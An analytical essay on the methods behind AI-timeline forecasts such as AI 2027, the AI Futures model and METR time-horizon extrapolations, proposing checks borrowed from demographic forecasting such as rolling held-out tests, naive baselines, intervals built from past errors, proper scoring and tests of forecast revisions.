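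The team paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes, agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, and withdrew one of its arguments for an accelerating trend. It did not accept the main conclusion, arguing that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length might have an infinite horizon, so the trend might have to bend upwards. Lifland had given this a 45% probability, and said that even without the upward bend the model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The team also defended using judgement where data were missing, because leaving out an important factor is a guess too. On the research benchmark, it replied reasonably that a pure curve fit would be absurd, because the fitted maximum score was half of what known solutions already achieve.

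Lifland said he had tried not to choose parameters that supported his existing views but "probably implicitly did to some extent". A revised version of the model gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, with a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

### Grading the story

AI 2027 contained dated figures for 2025. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace the scenario predicted, and they put overall progress at about 65% of that pace. Later data raised the estimate to about 75%, and by August the team put it at 70% to 90%.

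- Revenue was ahead. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The story had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph.
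- The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was behind, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Demographers would call this a jump-off error.

The evaluation came after the fact, but the forecast was a single path without intervals, so its coverage can't be calculated. The result also depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders scored their own forecast, although they published every prediction and outcome.

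### The December 2025 model

In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a new model. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding, meaning the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The Automated Coder is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* keeps the idea of an effective compute requirement from Cotra and Davidson but estimates it from METR's data:

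1. Relate the time horizon to effective compute instead of to the calendar.
2. Choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and read off the effective compute that corresponds to it.
3. Project the company's training compute, its compute for experiments and its research staff. Together these produce better software, with diminishing returns.
4. As effective compute grows, let AI do more of the coding, which speeds up the software research in step 3.
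5. The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches the amount found in step 2.

After that milestone, the model follows AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI matches and then surpasses the best human researcher. The model's makers say only some of the parameters are based on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

| Quantity | Basis |
|---|---|
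| Time horizons so far | METR's measurements |
| Current doubling time | Judgement, informed by the same measurements |
| Whether successive doublings get easier | Judgement |
| Horizon that an Automated Coder needs | Judgement |
| How much AI speeds up coding now | Surveys and experiments that disagree |
| How fast research taste improves | How quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures |

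The forecast depends heavily on the horizon an Automated Coder needs and on whether the trend accelerates. Kokotajlo didn't know whether an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years. When he replaced the accelerating trend with a steady exponential and kept his other parameters the same, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, even a steady exponential gave 2030.

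The speed-up estimates differ because Anthropic's researchers reported productivity gains of more than 100%, while a METR study found that people systematically overestimate how much AI helps them.

### If compute growth slows

Simple extrapolation of the horizon assumes that whatever has driven its growth will continue. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker examined what happens if compute growth slows. They assume that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, their model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving one halves the other. Using OpenAI's compute projections, they found that an 80% horizon of one month would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies.

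Their model assumes there can be no runaway in which AI improves its own software without more compute. The AI Futures model allows for one, and projecting slower growth in compute and staff delayed its forecast of a superhuman coder by only about a year. The data so far can't show which model is right.

### The medians in order

Newspapers reported in January 2026 that the AI 2027 team had pushed back its date for superhuman AI. They compared the year the team had considered most likely in April 2025 with medians published later. In a distribution with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median. The team's medians in April 2025 were already later than 2027.

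The model's output also differs from the forecasters' own views, which allow for mistakes and for factors the model leaves out. The table lists the two separately and gives the milestone for each.

| Date | Milestone | Model's median | Forecasters' own median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 and 2028 (two versions) | Lifland 2030 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2032 (Lifland's inputs) | – |
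| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2029 (Kokotajlo's inputs), late 2030 (Lifland's) | Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | – | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | – | Kokotajlo about the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 | More likely than not by the end of 2027 |

With the same inputs, the December model put the superhuman coder more than a year after the Automated Coder. The difference between 2027 in the first row and 2030 in the third therefore reflects a change of definition as well as a change of forecast.

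In December, Lifland's own distribution for the Automated Coder had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. He used his judgement to set the 90th percentile 23 years later than the model's 2062. His 80% interval is about as wide as the one from Epoch AI's Direct Approach model in 2023, despite the switch to forecasting from measured abilities.

For years, both men have also given dates for the arrival of AGI, meaning roughly an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The group calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The dates are their own median estimates, not the output of a model.

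| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The two forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart in 2026. Lifland attributes one of his revisions partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner, so the two forecasts are not independent readings of the evidence.

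### Later because of the model, sooner because of the data

Lifland set every parameter to its median and used the accelerating trend. With those settings, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved back five years between April and December 2025, from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
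| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Treating compute for experiments as an input | about 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this revision came from new observations, which showed the 80% horizon growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. Most of the rest came from correcting the model. The earlier version had assumed, without the team noticing, that software improvements would never become harder to find. It also had a bug that overestimated how useful the AI systems of the next few years would be for research. Outcomes in 2025 could hardly have exposed either mistake, because both mainly affected the forecast for later years.

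The next revision shortened the timelines instead, mostly because of new data. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend, and the newest models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

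Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier, roughly a third of his total shift. The update includes no such change for Lifland, whose median moved at least as far.

In August the AI Futures Project added two ways to set the compute requirement that avoid the time horizon. One uses companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Suppose that uplift minus one doubles every D months. The time until the Automated Coder is then

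D × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is the uplift today and U the uplift that an Automated Coder would give. Kokotajlo's values were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for D, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. The weak point is u. Using 1.04, the bottom of the range that a METR study found and roughly the lowest value he considered plausible, the answer is 44 months. If u is 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, it is 13 months.

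The medians moved only slightly in August. Kokotajlo noted that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date, and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the parameters for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unintentionally favoured their existing views.

The August update also turned the group's dates into conditional projections, which apply only if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, it was unclear whether the dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI development. Such a slowdown would now make the dates impossible to score.

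### The November surprise

In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

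This is one of the few times a published model in this line of work has been tested against an outcome to which it had assigned a probability, and it did badly. But the outcome is itself an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale across that range, which reproduces the 1.7-fold figure, AI's contribution would be between about 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. The low end would have been much less surprising under the model.

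In response, the team ran its existing model many times and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This milestone, which is harder than the Automated Coder, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In December 2025, Lifland had given even the Automated Coder only a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027.

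New data clearly caused this revision, but the size of the change depends on the old model. Filtering that model's simulations against the data is sound if its structure is right and only its parameters were uncertain. When the data fall in the last 4% of a model's distribution, a wrong structure becomes a more likely explanation. The few simulations that pass the filter have the most extreme parameters, and the structure determines how fast they progress from there. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations depend less on that structure, and most still give the second half of 2027.

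Cotra read METR's report similarly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her 2020 forecast had a median of 2050.

Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier post, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he disputes the conclusions the AI Futures team drew from them. He thinks that more compute for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. If so, the pace depends on how fast Anthropic can add chips as well as on how good its AI has become. He also argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything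 may require data from other fields, which faster AI research would not supply. The team forecasts both for 2027, but the first could arrive on time and the second years late.

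## Which demographic checks could be applied to AI forecasts now

Nobody can score a forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive until it arrives or the forecast dates pass. But these forecasts depend on quantities that people already measure, such as the compute used in the largest training run, the price of a FLOP, AI companies' revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete. Forecasters could check their methods against those quantities now, using seven practices from demography.

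### Rolling held-out tests of the inputs

The result of a held-out test can depend on its starting year. The regional fertility model, for example, had good coverage when tested from 1995 but poor coverage from 1990. Demographers therefore repeat the test from many starting years. Duerst, Schöley and Bohk-Ewald (2023), in *A Validation Workflow for Mortality Forecasting*, did this for the Lee–Carter model of death rates, using data on women in 24 rich countries. They fitted the model to 30 years of data, forecast the next 20, then moved the whole window forward by a year and started again. A country with 70 years of data gives more than twenty forecasts this way.

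They then compared the errors with the change in trend, meaning the yearly change in life expectancy during the forecast minus that during the previous 30 years. Lee–Carter continues past trends, so it did well for starting years from 1980 onwards, when life expectancy was rising slowly and steadily. It did badly for earlier starting years, just before life expectancy began to rise by half a year or more every year. Its forecasts of how widely ages at death would vary were sometimes 80% too high. The comparison shows when the method fails and how large its errors are.

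A forecaster could fit a growth rate to five years of AI training compute, project the next three years, score the projection, then move forward a year and repeat. Data from 2010 to 2025 would give nine forecasts, but they would cover only three non-overlapping three-year periods. They would also all come from a single world series, whereas the demographers had data for 24 countries. The same test works for FLOP per dollar.

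Nobody appears to have published the full exercise, but one old trend illustrates what it might find. OpenAI reported in 2018 that training compute was doubling every three and a half months, a figure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also cites. Three years at that rate would give growth of about 1,250-fold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, puts growth since 2010 at four- to sixfold a year, or 64- to 216-fold over three years, so the projection would have been roughly 6 to 20 times too high. Cotra's figure for algorithms, by contrast, was much too low, so AI forecasters can't correct their inputs by always raising them.

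Algorithmic progress is harder to test because nobody can observe it directly. Ho and colleagues compared how much less compute later models needed to match an earlier one, and how much ability rose among models trained with similar compute, but they had too few models to check whether the rate depends on scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* infers a rate of about 3.5-fold a year from time horizons, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. Compounded over three years, the ends of that interval differ by almost four orders of magnitude, so nearly any forecast would pass. For now, the test is worth running on compute and prices.

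### Naive baselines

Cohort fertility is the number of children that women born in a given year will have over their lives. To forecast it, demographers must estimate the births still to come for women in their twenties and thirties. In 2018 Christina Bohk-Ewald and two colleagues compared the main methods and found that complex ones hardly did better than simple ones. Few methods consistently beat assuming that the latest birth rate at each age would not change.

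A more recent test on Nordic data had a similar result. *Calibrating Probabilistic Forecast Paths on Past Forecast Errors*, by Duerst, Schöley and colleagues, compares two models of the total fertility rate. One assumes that women will gradually stop postponing births, which raises fertility. The other keeps birth rates at their latest level. The paper also rebuilds the first model's intervals from that model's past errors. The table shows how the 80% intervals performed in forecasts of up to 47 years.

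| Model | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponement ends | 47% | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| Birth rates frozen | 70% | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Postponement ends, intervals rebuilt from past errors | 75% | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The model based on demographic theory did worse than the frozen-rate model, which has no such theory, until the team corrected it. But the comparison favored the corrected model. For Finland and Sweden, the team estimated the model's errors from forecasts of 1974–2020 and 1975–2021, then tested the corrected intervals on 1976–2022, which is almost the same data. The team also didn't rebuild the frozen-rate intervals in the same way, and they might have improved as much.

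An AI forecaster could set the same kind of baseline for each input. The table compares Cotra's growth assumptions for 2020 to 2025 with a baseline that continues the trend already published by 2020.

| Growth from 2020 to 2025 | Published trend continued | Cotra | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 100,000-fold | 4,000-fold | 5,000-fold |
| Algorithms | 13-fold | 4-fold | about 240-fold |

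Cotra's forecast of training compute was nearly right, while the baseline was 20 times too high. On algorithms, the baseline was about 18 times too low, and Cotra was about 65 times too low because she replaced the trend measured on image recognition with a slower one. Comparing arrival dates would not have shown that her judgement made the compute forecast better and the algorithms forecast worse.

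A forecaster also has to fix the baseline in advance, because someone who picks it afterwards can make almost any forecast look good or bad. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older one. Todd often put his forecasts about halfway between the two, and AI stayed on the faster one. The AI Futures Project's November update includes simple extrapolations alongside its full model. If the group also published each method's predictions for next year's time horizons or revenue, readers could check whether the full model is more accurate.

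### Intervals from past errors

Duerst and colleagues rebuilt their intervals by taking the logarithm of the ratio of actual to predicted fertility for each past forecast. They fitted a distribution to these errors that widens with the number of years ahead, then reshaped 5,000 simulated futures to match it. The distribution can be lopsided, so the method also lowers the central forecast of a model that has usually forecast too high. For Finland in 2070, the median fell from 1.56 to 1.44 children per woman, and the 95% interval moved from 1.20–2.03 to about 1.1–1.7. The new interval is wider than the old one in the first few years and narrower at long range.

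The simpler method, which divides and multiplies a projection by a factor k, suits effective compute well because compute grows by multiplication. Cotra's path to 2025 was about 45 times too low, so k could be set at 45. A forecaster who expects effective compute to grow 100,000-fold by 2030 would then give an interval from about 2,200-fold to 4.5 million-fold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a factor of 45 would move the date it passes any fixed requirement by about 20 months either way.

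The difficulty is attaching a probability to that interval. If the next error is as likely to be larger than the last one as smaller, an interval based on a single past error has a 50% chance of containing the outcome. In general, the next error stays within the largest of n comparable past errors with probability

n / (n + 1)

A forecaster needs four past errors for an 80% interval and nineteen for a 95% interval. The study that proposed k for population forecasts had 212 past errors.

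If errors on a logarithmic scale follow a normal distribution centred on zero, one error is enough to calculate an 80% interval, but the interval is very wide. Its half-width is 3.1 times the error, and for a 95% interval it is 12.7 times the error. After a 45-fold miss, the 80% interval extends by a factor of about 120,000 in either direction, or five years of growth. The 95% interval extends by a factor of about 10^21, which is too wide to be useful.

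Counting the misses that others have calculated doesn't help much. Alexander's comparison gives a 230-fold miss and Crox's a 2,500-fold one, but both describe the same five years and mostly the same surprise. Rolling tests would supply more errors, though from overlapping periods.

Some AI forecasters already widen their intervals by judgement. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Halstead lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, because he thought the model was too confident. Lifland moves his own dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He did the same in April 2025, when he put the superhuman coder in 2030 while the model gave the end of 2028, and he thinks 2030 now looks closer to right. That is a correction based on past error, but on only one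 case.

### Splitting the error

Keilman and the National Research Council separated errors in the starting population from errors in the assumed rates. Errors in forecasts of effective compute are easier to separate because effective compute is a product, so the errors in its factors add on a logarithmic scale. The table breaks down Cotra's error for 2020 to 2025 in orders of magnitude.

| Input | Cotra's growth per year | Measured growth per year | Error over five years |
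|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4 | 3.5 | 0.3 too high |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 too low |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3 | 1.8 too low |

Her forecast of training compute looked accurate partly because the errors in its two components cancelled out. This calculation is rough because the measured figure for chips covers only the years since 2023 and the growth factors are rounded.

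Starting values need a separate check. At the price Cotra settled on in 2022, 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, her $1 billion training run would have used about eight times as much compute as the largest known run of 2025. Either developers paid more per FLOP or they spent less than $1 billion on the run, and only the run's actual cost could show which. Newer forecasts' starting values can be checked too. Halstead noted in August 2026 that the AI Futures model's input data dated from the previous December and that he now expected more spending on AI infrastructure than he had then. Comparing the old inputs with current ones would show how much of the forecast's error was already present in its starting values.

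Errors in the model's structure are much harder to isolate because of how forecasters measure algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* calculates it as

growth of A = (growth of Y ÷ e) − growth of C

where A is algorithmic efficiency, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and e is how strongly the horizon responds to compute. Algorithmic progress is again whatever compute doesn't explain, so a structural error would show up as an error in an input.

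Forecasters can avoid this problem by measuring algorithmic progress independently, as Gundlach and colleagues did by retraining old and new designs. Their estimate of the total gain since 2012 was 6.5 times smaller than an earlier one, and the gap might come from better training data, many small improvements or errors in their extrapolation. They also found that two changes whose benefits grow with compute make up 88% of the gain they measured, on a logarithmic scale. If that is right, a forecaster who misjudges compute will also misjudge algorithmic progress.

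Some modellers already doubt that a single measure of compute is adequate. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, describes effective compute as a simplification that leaves out many features of algorithmic progress. The AI Futures team writes that treating training compute as a single quantity that determines ability seems "increasingly fraught".

The most useful way to separate input errors from model errors now is to put the actual inputs into an old model and compare the abilities it predicts with the real ones. Suppose a 2025 model predicts a time horizon from training compute, experiment compute and staff. In 2027 anyone could enter the real figures for all three. If the model then gets the horizon right, its earlier error came from the inputs, but if it still misses, something is wrong with its parameters or structure. Crox updated the inputs of Davidson's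 model, but used them to produce a new arrival date, which nobody can check yet.

### Scoring dated intermediate forecasts

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The interval score is one example, and the Brier score, used for yes-or-no questions, is another. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Demographers have been slow to use such rules. Keilman found that few of them knew about scoring functions, even as more of them published probabilities.

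Many AI forecasts come due within a year or two, so forecasters already have many to score. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP that collects such forecasts. Todd, who joined it in August 2025, reviewed five of his forecasts in October 2026. Three were inside his intervals or on course to be, and the other two were much too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on a programming test by the same date, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

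Intervals like his can't be scored until they have a probability attached, which was also the problem with the UN's old high and low variants. His range for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was about 5 to 9 hours, or 0.85 doublings wide. If the horizon turned out to be 12 hours, the range would miss by 0.42 doublings. As an 80% interval, it would then score 0.85 + 10 × 0.42, or about 5.0, and as a 50% interval, 0.85 + 4 × 0.42, or about 2.5.

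A forecast about mathematics is an example of how to score a probability on a yes-or-no question. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If that result holds up, his Brier score is 0.93², or about 0.86, while an answer of 50% would have scored a better 0.25. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for such a result was about 2054. That median would be about 28 years too late, but calculating a Brier score for the group would require the probability the researchers gave to a solution by the end of 2026.

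The AI Futures Project graded AI 2027 differently, by dividing actual progress by predicted progress. This ratio is easy to understand but is not a proper score. If one quantity moves at half the predicted pace and another at one and a half times the predicted pace, the average is a perfect grade. The result also depends on which predictions stay on the list. By August 2026 the team had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one on which AI had made only a fifth of the predicted gain. It also wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure of public attention to AI, its worst miss. Both choices may be reasonable, but forecasters can avoid the question by fixing the list and the scoring rule when they publish the forecast.

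Forecasts of a single distant event benefit most from intermediate predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date but says it would have been better to predict earlier developments too. The piece puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. That forecast will soon have a Brier score of either 0.004 or 0.88, but one score is little evidence of the forecaster's skill.

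### Do revisions follow a pattern?

A forecaster who expects to raise a forecast next year should raise it now. The economist William Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this into a test that needs no outcomes, only a series of forecasts of the same thing. Let F(t) be the expected value of the outcome Y, given everything known at time t:

F(t) = E[Y | information at t]

The next forecast uses more information, but the average of all the forecasts it might turn out to be, seen from time t, is still F(t). So the expected revision is zero:

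E[F(t+1) − F(t) | information at t] = 0

Forecasters know their past revisions when they make a new forecast, so those revisions should not help anyone predict the next one. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of them, a revision tended to go in the same direction as the one before. The forecasters seem to have responded to news too slowly, spreading their response over several revisions.

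A rough version of the test is to count how often the revisions change direction. If every revision were equally likely to go up or down, long runs in one direction would be rare. The table applies this test to three series. The UN figures come from *Human population projections*, an encyclopedia article, and the AGI dates come from the AI Futures Project's history of its authors' forecasts, extended to April 2026.

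| Forecast | Successive revisions | Changes of direction | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, population in 2100 (2004–2024 editions) | +1.8, +0.3, 0, −0.3, −0.5, −0.2 billion | 1 out of 4 | 31% |
| Kokotajlo, median date for AGI (2018–2026) | −20, −20, −1, −2, +1, +1.5, +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 years | 2 out of 8 | 14% |
| Lifland, median date for AGI (2021–2026) | −10, −12, −3, −3, −1, +2, +2, −0.5, −1.5 years | 2 out of 8 | 14% |

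All three series contain runs of revisions in the same direction, as Nordhaus's did, but chance could easily have produced runs this long. The counts leave out revisions of zero. The UN's first revision covers several editions, and Kokotajlo's colleague reconstructed his earliest dates from old answers to slightly different questions. Lifland and Kokotajlo also influence each other, so their two series are not independent evidence.

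Revisions to arrival dates are also hard to judge before the arrival. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't already arrived, with a median ten years away. Every year without AGI moves the median one year later, and the forecaster knows this in advance. The forecast is still efficient, because an early arrival would have moved the date sharply earlier. But anyone checking the record before AGI arrives sees only the years without it. A run of later dates, like Kokotajlo's in 2025, is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a run of earlier ones, like Lifland's from 2021 to April 2025.

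The test works better on the probability of an event by a fixed date, because Nordhaus's argument applies to it exactly. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that Kokotajlo had lowered his chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. In November all the authors gave at least 35%. These two revisions went in opposite directions, so they don't suggest a pattern.

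Probabilities also make it possible to check the size of a revision. If a 30% forecast is sound, the chance that it ever rises to 80% is at most 30/80, or 37.5%, because 80% of the forecasts that reach 80% must come true and only 30% of all those that start at 30% do. The UN's probability that world population will peak this century rose from 30% to 80%, which is unusual but not alarming. The AI Futures model assigned a probability of less than 4% to the speed-up that METR's central estimate implies. If METR's report makes that speed-up about an even chance, the probability has risen from under 4% to about 50%, which should happen to a sound forecast at most about 8% of the time.

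Economists have far more revisions to work with. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 from 1978 to 1982. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.3 between successive revisions from zero takes about 43 revisions, or more than ten years of quarterly updates. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, recommends pooling revisions across events when each has few. An AI forecaster could do this by publishing quarterly forecasts for many quantities, such as the largest training run of 2028 or the price of a FLOP in 2030. But pooling would help less than the number of revisions suggests, because growing spending on compute pushes up compute, benchmarks and task length together, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats these trends as independent lines of evidence.

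### Vintages, open code and outside reviewers

Scoring a forecast or testing its revisions requires an unaltered copy of it, which takes almost no effort to keep. The UN has published 28 dated editions of its population projections, and anyone can go back to an old one. The AI Futures Project keeps dated copies of its authors' forecasts online, so in November it could report what its August model had implied.

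Old copies of a forecast are less useful when its assumptions or definitions change. In August, when the AI Futures team made its forecasts conditional on no deliberate slowdown, it edited its supporting documents to match. Publishing new documents beside the unedited old ones would have kept a clearer record. The group's main milestone has also changed twice since April 2025. A forecaster can address this problem by running the old model, unchanged, on each quarter's new data and publishing the results beside the new model's. The difference between the two sets of results is the effect of the modelling changes. This takes some staff time, and it is uncomfortable to publish a model one no longer believes.

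Adrian Raftery's group budgeted for software from the start of its work with the UN in 2006. In an interview in *Demographic Research*, he credits much of the project's success to free programs that other people could run. The programs let UN staff who knew the countries but not the statistics adjust the life expectancy curves of particular countries by hand. The group then studied those adjustments and built them into the model's starting assumptions for the 2017 edition.

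AI forecasters have also benefited from letting outsiders examine their models. Anyone can change the inputs to the AI Futures model on its website, and a physicist who went through the AI 2027 code found mistakes that the team then fixed. But most of the important parameters are set by judgement, and reading the code can't show whether they are right. This kind of review also depends on a skilled outsider volunteering weeks of work.

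Before adopting Raftery's fertility model, the UN invited several country specialists and six leading demographers, including Keilman, to review it in December 2009. They supported it almost unanimously, yet the UN dropped the model's long-run fertility level of 2.1 children per woman after one edition. An expert panel can therefore approve a weak structural assumption. The UN also published the model's probabilities alongside its official figures for several years before relying on them fully in 2015, which gave the field time to find problems.

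Cotra and Davidson sought comments from many people but chose the reviewers themselves. An outside panel for AI forecasts would need members picked by someone else, including people who disagree with the forecasters, such as Tadepalli. The main drawback is delay. The UN took eleven years from its first contact with Raftery to its first fully probabilistic edition, while the AI Futures team published its November update quickly because of "the urgency of the topic" and warned that the modelling might contain errors. A panel could hardly review every quarterly update, but it could review the method once a year and let the forecasters use the approved version between reviews.

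## What population forecasting has that AI forecasting lacks

An AI forecaster could correctly predict spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress and still be decades wrong about the arrival date, because the date also depends on how much effective compute the milestone needs. Davidson's and Crox's figures for that requirement differ by nearly four orders of magnitude, and nobody can measure it until the milestone arrives.

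Demographers and AI forecasters both use things they can measure to predict the future. But demographers have an accounting identity, a population that turns over slowly, many countries to learn from, an outcome that everyone defines in much the same way, and new results every year. AI forecasters have at best partial substitutes for these.

### From compute to capability

A population changes only through births, deaths and migration. Someone who knew today's population and all three numbers for the next twenty years could calculate the future population exactly, even in a country unlike any before it. Forecasters still have to estimate those three numbers, and the UN's curve for falling fertility is a fit to past data like any other, but they need only arithmetic to get from the estimates to a future population.

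AI forecasters have an identity for the first part of their calculation, since dollars times FLOP per dollar gives FLOP. The step from FLOP to what a system can do is a fitted curve. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill and his colleagues relate METR's time horizon Y to algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C by

ln Y = α + γ × (ln A + ln C)

where α is a constant and γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. They put γ at about 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. To test the formula, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same training methods. They allowed each family its own level on each benchmark, and a single slope then explained 91% of the remaining variation. The figure rose to 95% when they corrected for how well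 each model's size matched its training data. But the data cover only about four orders of magnitude of compute, and in the uncorrected data the largest models fell a little below the line. The team doesn't call the evidence decisive, and says it can't guarantee that the relationship holds after 2025.

The forecast is sensitive to small changes in γ. With γ at 0.454, a developer needs about 4 million times the effective compute to make the horizon a thousand times as long. If γ fell to 0.35 beyond the range of the data, the developer would need nearly 400 million times the effective compute. At tenfold growth a year, that would take about two years longer.

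The forecaster must then decide what horizon the milestone requires, and cannot find that by fitting a curve. Kokotajlo once thought an Automated Coder might need a horizon of one month or of 100 years. At a doubling time of four months, the horizon would take almost three and a half years to grow from the first length to the second. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

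Their favourite substitute is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. This makes the target easier to estimate. Their full model puts the uplift from an Automated Coder at 32 and Kokotajlo prefers 20, but the difference moves his date by only three or four months. The uncertainty is instead in today's uplift and how fast it is growing. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means that uplift minus one doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo assumed five months, because a single unusually strong model explains part of the jump and because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower. With two months, his Automated Coder would arrive about a year sooner. That is still a wide gap, but a company could narrow it by timing its engineers with and without AI, which isn't yet possible for the uplift from an Automated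 Coder because none exists.

### People alive now and chips on order

More than 70% of the people who will be alive in 2046 are alive today. The world has about 130 million births a year, so the 9.5 billion people the UN expects in 2046 include only about 2.6 billion who are not yet born. If births fell 20% short of the forecast every year until then, the forecast total would be only 5% or 6% too high. The shortfall would not affect a forecast of the number of people over 20.

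AI has some inertia too, because companies plan data centres and order chips years ahead. OpenAI's projections, which Whitfill and his colleagues used, show its compute growing at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. But these are spending plans, and investors can change their minds. Hardware is also only part of effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, hardware supplies between 40% and 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from better algorithms, which developers can't order in advance.

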